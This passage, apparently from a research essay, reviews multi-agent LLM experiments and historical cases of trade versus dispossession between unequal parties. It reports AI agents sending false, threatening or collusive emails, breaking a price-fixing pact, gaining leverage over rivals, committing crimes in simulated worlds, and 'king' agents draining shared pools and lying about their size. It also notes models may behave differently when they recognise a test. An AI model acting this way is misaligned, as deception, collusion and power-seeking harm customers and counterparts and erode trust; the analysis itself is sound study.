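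Halving the number of questions made competing agents pick the same one more often, about 17 times per run instead of 13, but the three smallest models still survived every round. In a separate test, an agent could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one model did this, four times in all. But sabotage gave an agent no energy, and agents had no way to steal, so the test measured their willingness to spoil questions for others more than their willingness to take energy from them.

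### How much depends on the instructions

Hansen and colleagues found that changing the stated goal affected agents' behaviour far more than halving the work did. In the main experiment, agents told to maximise their own energy never donated any. When told to maximise the group's total energy, a small Gemma model gave energy away in 29% of its actions. As a result, it shut down in two of the five runs, which never happened when it was told to maximise its own energy.

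Donations also depended on need. In a version where producing text used less energy, no agent shut down and none donated under either goal. The group-minded agents donated to revive others and had no general habit of evening out wealth.

In the test without food, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% when the instructions included a sentence saying it was a player in a simulation game. With six trials per version, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that the original attacks reflected a real survival instinct. It could equally mean that the model was continuing two different kinds of story, one about desperate survivors and one about a friendly game.

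*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) likewise finds that agents tend to cooperate when the prompt describes a non-zero-sum game with several rounds. Cooperation often benefits the players in such games, so the agents may be responding to their incentives. They may also be responding to words that usually go with cooperation in human writing.

### Competing businesses

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, gives agents more ways to gain from one another. Typically, four agents each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, starting with $500. They buy stock from suppliers, set their own prices, email one another, and can transfer goods or money. Each agent's score is its own profit. Agents can't seize a rival's stock, so they can take only through deception, pressure or price-fixing.

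*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulated years, with 13 models. The instructions neither encouraged nor forbade misconduct. About 12.6% of the emails contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or a proposal to collude against customers. Such emails appeared in every run, and false claims made up about 65% of them.

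It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. Eugene Soltes, a Harvard business professor who studied the same simulations, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the misconduct "was not an accident", but he was describing selected cases. Li and colleagues found openly stated bad intent in only 33 of the 218 flagged emails for which they had the sender's reasoning, and in none of the 131 that made false factual claims. They saw only summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed some. Still, many agents may have believed what they wrote. For example, an agent that wrongly remembers paying a rival leaves the rival short of money without intending to cheat.

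Two circumstances made bad emails more likely:

- **Low stock.** An agent with little left to sell had 1.58 times the odds of sending one, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. When two other AI models judged the emails instead, the effect was smaller and could have been chance. Falling revenue had no detectable effect.
- **Bad treatment.** An agent that had recently received such an email from a rival had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. This held up in every check that Li and colleagues made.

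So the evidence that agents respond to how others treat them is stronger than the evidence that they respond to scarcity. Neither result comes from an experiment that varied only the factor in question.

A round in July 2026, described by TechCrunch and quoted in Reece (2026), shows how an agent could gain by breaking an agreement. The agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When its rivals agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This lowered its profit on each bottle from 65 cents to 64, but would win it nearly all the customers if they bought from the cheapest machine.

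According to TechFeed, Sol finished that round with about $7,400, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with $3,200. One round isn't enough to show that the broken promise determined this ranking. The agreement would have taken money from customers, who were a cent better off when Sol broke it.

An agent could also win by trading honestly. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as "basically clean" in a round that it won by charging less. Anthropic's Mythos, by contrast, used trade to gain power over a competitor, without taking any of its stock. Mythos became the competitor's wholesale supplier, and the competitor came to depend on it so heavily that Mythos could dictate its prices.

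### Rules that agents make and rules that others enforce

Many experiments on restraint build on GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units and collapses if fewer than 5 remain. Whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, up to the 100-unit limit, so five agents can each take 10 units from a full lake every round without shrinking the stock. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recounts that most groups in 2024 still failed to preserve the resource, though *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger commercial models did better.

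*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents govern such a fishery. They write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can fine an agent that catches too much, move fish from one agent to another, or expel someone. The experiment has three levels of scarcity: more than enough fish for all five agents to live on, exactly enough, and too few.

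The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, but then voted those laws down. Giving the agents longer to reason or a reserve of fish helped somewhat. Not every rejected law was a failure to cooperate, because when there isn't enough for five, the law that saves four takes everything from the fifth. Refusing to seize can then doom the whole group. Still, the agents sometimes sacrificed others or themselves while expressing ethical concern.

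Stating a rule is often not enough to make agents follow it. The company Emergence AI ran five simulated worlds of ten agents each for just over two weeks. Euronews (2026) reports that all the agents had to earn energy and that the rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The crime counts below come from IFLScience.

| Models in the world | Crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | No crime |
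| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All the agents died because they neglected their own survival |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The world ended after about four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes were still rising at the end |
| Mixed | 352 | Crimes levelled off after seven agents died |

The counts overstate theft because they include arson and assault, in which the attacker takes nothing. There was also only one world of each kind. In the Grok world, one agent punched another early on, and a third agent stole computing credits from the victim a little over an hour later.

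*Emergence World* (2026) describes a Claude agent that broke no rules in 1,826 actions among other Claudes but committed three violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed world. The paper treats this as a sign that bad norms spread, but three violations are too few to show that. If the agent had broken rules at the mixed-world rate in both worlds, it would have had about a one-in-four chance of committing no violations among the other Claudes.

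Enforcement seems to work better, though the evidence is thin. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a review, cites work by Syrnikov and colleagues in which agents colluded in a simulated market until institutions strictly enforced the rules. The review adds that such studies often have only two agents, which follow a fixed procedure. They also have an enforcer that the agents can't defeat.

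### When one agent is stronger

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested what happens when one agent has more power than the others. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to $120, but the pool disappears if less than $12 remains. An agent earns a point for every $3 it takes and a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool.

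Among equals, everyone chooses at the same time and can take at most $30. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the fourth version, the king can lie to the others about the size of the pool.

Borah ran each version five times with each of 11 models. The share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than in the games among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The table gives that share for six of the models.

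| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the kings that emptied the pool early also hurt themselves. If all four agents take $15 a round, the pool recovers after each round and each agent earns 20 points a round, or 240 in all. If the king instead takes the remaining $75 in the first round, it earns 25 points and then nothing. Taking everything benefits the king only in the last round, when it has no future earnings to lose. A selfish king that planned well would hold back until then. In the surviving runs that Borah illustrates for GPT-4o and o3, the king did roughly this, taking little at first and a large share at the end.

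The models could apparently work this out, since in separate tests all six chose the more profitable long-term strategy at least 92% of the time. Being king somehow led most of them to act against what they knew. The word "king" wasn't the cause, because when Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels, GPT-4o mini still emptied the pool in all five runs and GPT-4o still preserved it in all five.

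A comparison with people suggests that such greed isn't inevitable. In an earlier lab experiment with the same payoffs, 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o took $17.40 in its first round and GPT-4o mini took $72.60. The people played only one round, so they had less reason than the models to leave anything.

Kings that could lie about the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds across the six models, and GPT-4o lied every time. Most of the models understated the pool, which would encourage the others to take less and leave more for the king.

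These results show why good behaviour among equals is a poor guide to behaviour with a decisive advantage. Llama 3.3 preserved the pool in every run among equals but in no run as king. Even the king had only a limited advantage, since it couldn't take back what the others had collected or stop them from collecting more. The others also had nothing to sell the king, so the game tests restraint but not whether a strong agent would rather trade than seize.

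The vending simulations do include trade, and Li and colleagues found no sign in them that more capable models singled out weaker ones for deception. But "capable" in that study means good at making money from a vending machine. No agent could overpower another, so the finding doesn't cover agents that could.

### Whether newer models behave better

Newer models don't consistently take less. In the test without food, GPT-4o usually attacked and GPT-4.1 never did. But GPT-5 ruined the pool as king in every run, which GPT-4o never did. The still newer Gemini 3.1 Flash preserved the pool every time.

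The vending tests show similar reversals. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, better behaviour in Opus 4.8, and worse behaviour again in Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was "basically clean", but the later GPT-5.6 Sol broke its own price agreement. These differences could reflect how each model was trained, but the competitors also varied between rounds.

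A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* notes that the models knew they were in a simulation and still chose to deceive. They might have treated deception as part of the game, as poker players treat bluffing, and been more honest with a real business. Or they might have behaved better than usual because they expected someone to read their emails.

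## Historical cases: trade and dispossession between unequal parties

Human history includes many encounters in which a stronger group could trade with a weaker one or take what it had, and the stakes were real, unlike those in a simulated vending business. Both sides of the debate about AI draw on this history. Defenders cite the dispossession of Native Americans, and critics cite small countries that live safely beside large ones. Four questions help in comparing the cases:

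- Did the stronger party need the weaker one's labour?
- Did both want the same rival resource?
- Could the weaker party resist?
- Did a third party enforce agreements between them?

### Treaties and battles on the American frontier

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, apply a bargaining model much like Fearon's to land disputes between white settlers and Native Americans. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that, in this model, whether the two sides fight or trade depends on how much they would lose by fighting compared with how hard it is to negotiate. Better weapons reduce the losses of the side that has them. Clear land rights make negotiating easier, because a buyer knows whom to pay.

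The record broadly fits the model. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties with Native Americans far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* puts the turning point nearer 1830. In 1871 Congress voted to ratify no more treaties.

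Anderson and McChesney give two main reasons for the change. The first is that farming tribes in the East had well-defined land, while the Plains tribes followed the bison, which made it harder for them to sell land or defend a claim to it. The second is the standing army. Settlers who wanted land had relied on their own militias, but now professional soldiers fought for them at the federal government's expense, and Anderson and McChesney argue that this was partly why war became more common. Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* adds, citing Anderson and McChesney, that professional soldiers gain personally from war even when the population as a whole loses.

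A later study, *European Recessions and Native American Conflict* (Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier, 2022), casts some doubt on the role of the army. It examined fighting in the American West from 1869 to 1890, using the dates of British recessions to isolate immigration unrelated to conditions on the frontier. Immigration combined with access to railways raised the probability of conflict by about 46%, while the size of the army had no significant effect. This suggests that demand for land mattered a great deal, but the study can't show what happened when the standing army replaced the militias, because the standing army existed throughout those years.

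### Purchases made under threat

A count of treaties also makes the early period look more voluntary than it was. In 1835, against the wishes of most Cherokee, a small faction signed a treaty that gave up the nation's land in the Southeast. Soldiers then forced the rest to leave, and thousands died. The agreement still counts as a treaty from the decades when treaties outnumbered battles.

In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, Kades accepts that the United States took little land by direct force, but rejects the choice between raid and trade as too simple. Kades argues that officials mixed purchase with bluffs, fraud and threats to get land as cheaply as possible.

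Settlers had good reason to avoid war with Native Americans. In King Philip's War, which ended in 1676, Native fighters damaged or destroyed more than half of Plymouth Colony's towns, and one in twelve of the colony's men died. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that buying land would cost less than fighting for it.

Kades uses a simple game to show how much pressure this allowed. Peace is worth 10 in total, and each side can be tough or conciliatory.

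| | Tribe is tough | Tribe is conciliatory |
|---|---|---|
| United States is tough | War: US 2, tribe 0 | US 9, tribe 1 |
| United States is conciliatory | US 3, tribe 7 | US 5, tribe 5 |

Each side does best to stand firm if it expects the other to give way, and to give way otherwise. The result therefore depends on which side can make its threats believable. The United States had more ways to do this than the tribes did, and it could also set them against one another.

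American law prevented the tribes from using the same tactic. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the government could buy Native land, so settlers and land companies couldn't bid against one another. This kept prices low.

Settlement also weakened the sellers before negotiations began. Imported diseases often killed 80% or 90% of a community when they first struck. Kades cites an estimate that the Native population of New England fell from 70,000 in 1600 to under 12,000 by 1675. Meanwhile, farmers cleared the forests, hunted the game and brought in livestock that competed with wild animals for food. This made land near a settlement less useful to people who lived partly by hunting, so they would accept less for it.

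*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models the settlement of Indigenous land in four steps. The settlers choose how much violence to use, the Indigenous group chooses how much to resist, the settlers offer a price, and the group accepts it or goes to war. The settlers use violence first because it lowers the price they later offer, even when the land then changes hands without a war. The model also predicts that settlers are more likely to make an acceptable offer to a group that depends on them economically, so peace can be a sign that the weaker side has become dependent.

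*The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992) offers some statistical support for this. It tested a similar theory on treaties and concluded that the government's military strength reduced the prices it paid.

Weaker parties didn't always receive even the low prices they had agreed to. In 1851 the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota for $1.41 million, or about six cents an acre. According to the Independent Institute, the government failed to pay what it had promised. After a crop failure in 1862, the Santee tried to take the land back but were defeated.

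### Furs, passage and farmland

Relations were better where Europeans wanted something Native people produced. Kades suggests this may explain why the French got on better with them than the British did. The French economy in North America depended on furs, and Native trappers were far more skilled than French ones. The British mostly wanted to farm, which required clearing the forests where Native people hunted.

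The historian Richard White, whom Kades also cites, argues instead that the French and the tribes of the Great Lakes accommodated each other because neither could win by force. The accommodation ended when the Americans became strong enough to dictate terms. The French needed Native labour and were also too weak to conquer the tribes, so we can't tell from this case which of the two kept the peace.

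Trade could also cause unintended harm. Smallpox struck the Pequot of Connecticut in the 1630s, soon after the British set up a trading post nearby, and reduced them from about 13,000 people to 3,000.

Travellers crossing the Plains wanted passage more than land, and they met less violence than films depict. Christianity Today's *Don’t Circle the Wagons* (2007), a review of a book by the historian Michael Tate, reports that Native Americans killed 362 emigrants between 1840 and 1860, while whites killed 426 Native Americans. Tate finds only eight organised massacres of wagon trains between 1840 and 1870. Most came late in the period, when the army was attacking Native people more often and they had become more aware that settlers were using up their resources.

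The history of the Sioux shows how quickly new demand for land could undo a settlement. As Del Angel and colleagues recount, the Sioux and their allies successfully defended their territory against the army in the 1860s, and an 1868 treaty gave them full control of their reservations. The army was willing to withdraw partly because new railways had made the disputed trail unnecessary. Then prospectors found gold in the Black Hills, on Sioux land, and the government sent troops and took the hills. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back.

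### When the stronger party needs labour

The fur trade suggests that being needed protects the weaker party, but the stronger party can also take labour by force. European colonists in the Americas needed so much African labour that traders shipped about 12.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. In Bales's terms, the need for people's labour can protect them from some kinds of incapacitation, since they must be able to work, but it can also give others a motive to dominate them.

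Working horses had no claim to the land that fed them, so they depended on farmers needing their labor, and tractors ended that need. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s, when roughly a quarter of the country's cropland grew feed for them. By 1960 there were about 3 million. Farmers didn't need to be hostile to horses to stop breeding them and use the land for other crops.

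The number of horses in the United States has since recovered to more than six million, mostly because people enjoy riding and racing them.

### Weaker parties that live securely

Weak producers have sometimes traded with people who could have robbed them. Economist Peter Leeson's *Trading With Bandits* describes villages in West Central Africa before colonial rule, where no government protected villagers from the stronger middlemen who came to buy their goods. The villagers took payment in advance and supplied the goods later, which left less to steal and gave the middlemen a reason to keep their debtors alive. They also charged travelling traders tribute to cover the risk of trade. But this credit worked only because the middlemen needed the villagers to produce the goods.

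Theory suggests that such arrangements are fragile. *Trade and Security, I* (Anderson and Marcouiller, 1997) models trade without a government. In the model, people trade only within a narrow range of conditions for attack and defence.

Kades cites research by John Umbeck, who found little violence among thousands of armed miners in remote camps with no officials during the California gold rush. Because guns made the miners equally dangerous, Umbeck expected their rules to give everyone claims of roughly equal value, and they did. California's Native people had no such parity with the newcomers, who dispossessed them. Their number fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 by 1870, through killing, disease and hunger.

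Outside help can make up for weakness. Costa Rica abolished its army in December 1948, and an armed force crossed the border from Nicaragua the same month. The Organization of American States investigated, and the two governments signed a pact of friendship early the next year. In 1990, Iraq invaded Kuwait and took its oil fields, but a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out within seven months. Both countries survived because other states chose to act, though the states that helped Kuwait also wanted oil.

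Minorities can depend on courts and police in the same way. The Amish, a religious community in North America, own farmland that their neighbours could use, and they refuse to fight. Yet they have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 now. Economic usefulness alone offers less security. Uganda's Asian minority ran much of the country's trade, but in 1972 the dictator Idi Amin gave most of them 90 days to leave, and the government took their businesses.

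### Trade and war between countries

The record is mixed on whether trade brings peace, an idea that goes back at least to Montesquieu in the eighteenth century. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) point out in *Make Trade Not War?* that trade and military conflict both increased in the late nineteenth century, before the First World War. They explain this by separating a country's trade with a possible enemy from its trade with everyone else.

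Suppose a country buys 30 units of goods a year from its neighbour, and a war would cut them off. If it can't get them elsewhere, it has a strong reason to settle any dispute. If it opens up to trade with the rest of the world and could replace 25 of the 30, it would lose only 5 in a war. It would then make fewer concessions, and a dispute would be more likely to turn into a war.

Martin and colleagues tested how trade affected military conflict between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. They accounted for lasting differences between pairs and for the possibility that peace causes trade rather than the reverse. Countries that traded more with each other were less likely to fight, but countries that traded more with the rest of the world were more likely to. Both kinds of trade grew over about 30 years of globalisation. Together they raised the probability of conflict by around 20% for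 countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart and had very little effect on more distant pairs.

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig also found a similar pattern within countries. *Civil Wars and International Trade* (2008) concludes that openness to trade may deter the most destructive civil wars, because they put foreign trade at risk, but may make smaller conflicts more likely, because foreign goods can replace domestic ones.

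This research supports Barnett's claim that trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace, but it implies that the protection depends on how hard each side would be to replace. An AI that could buy the same goods from other AIs would lose little by fighting people, even if it had traded with them heavily.

### Comparing the cases with AI

| Case | Needed the weaker party's labour | Wanted the same rival resource | Weaker party could resist | Third party enforced agreements | Outcome |
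|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French fur trade | Yes | Not much | Yes | No | Mostly peaceful trade |
| Early New England | Not much | Yes, land | Yes, at first | No | Purchases, then war |
| American farming settlement | No | Yes, land | Less and less | No | Dispossession |
| Travellers on the Plains | Sometimes | Partly, game and grass | Yes | No | Mostly peaceful at first |
| West Central African villages | Yes | No | Not much | No | Trade |
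| Atlantic slavery | Yes | The labour itself | Seldom | No | Enslavement |
| American working horses | Yes, then no | Yes, cropland | No | No | Numbers fell by almost 90% |
| Costa Rica | No | No | Not much | Yes | Security |
| Kuwait | No | Yes, oil | Not much | Yes, after the invasion | Conquest, then recovery |
| The Amish | Not much | Yes, farmland | No | Yes | Security and growth |
| Ugandan Asians | Yes | Yes, businesses | No | No | Expulsion |

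AI would probably resemble different cases at different stages of its development. While it still needed human workers and couldn't easily overpower people, its relationship with them would be closest to the fur trade. If it later stopped needing workers and could easily overpower people, but still wanted the same land and energy as they did, the relationship would be closer to farming settlement.

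It is harder to say who would enforce agreements between humans and AI. Human courts and armies could enforce agreements with early AI systems, but they belong to the human side. No third party has authority over both humanity and AI, as a state has over the Amish and their neighbours. Other AI systems might enforce agreements if they wanted them kept, or they might share in the gains from breaking them.

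AI also differs from all these cases in that developers have at least some influence over its goals, which could help people. Native Americans, for example, had no say in what settlers wanted. But settlers needed the same food, water and air as the people they displaced, so they had reason to keep the land fit for humans, and an AI might have no such reason.

These 11 cases were chosen to illustrate an argument, and they can't settle any of this. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, so the cases can't cover them all or separate the effect of each feature from the others. Several answers in the table are also open to dispute. On the American frontier, the army, the railways, immigration and the kind of tribe settlers met all changed within a few decades, which is why scholars still disagree about what caused the wars.

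Advocates can also choose cases by their outcome without meaning to. A survey of Europe today would include Liechtenstein and Luxembourg, which are safe beside much larger neighbours, but leave out the small states that disappeared. There were some 300 German states in 1789 and only 39 in 1815, and by 1871 one empire had absorbed most of those. A list of famous conquests has the opposite fault, because it leaves out neighbours who never fought.

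Martin and colleagues largely avoid this problem by including pairs of countries that stayed at peace as well as pairs that fought. But every country in their data had a human government and depended on human workers, so we can learn little from even the best of this evidence about a stronger party that needs neither.
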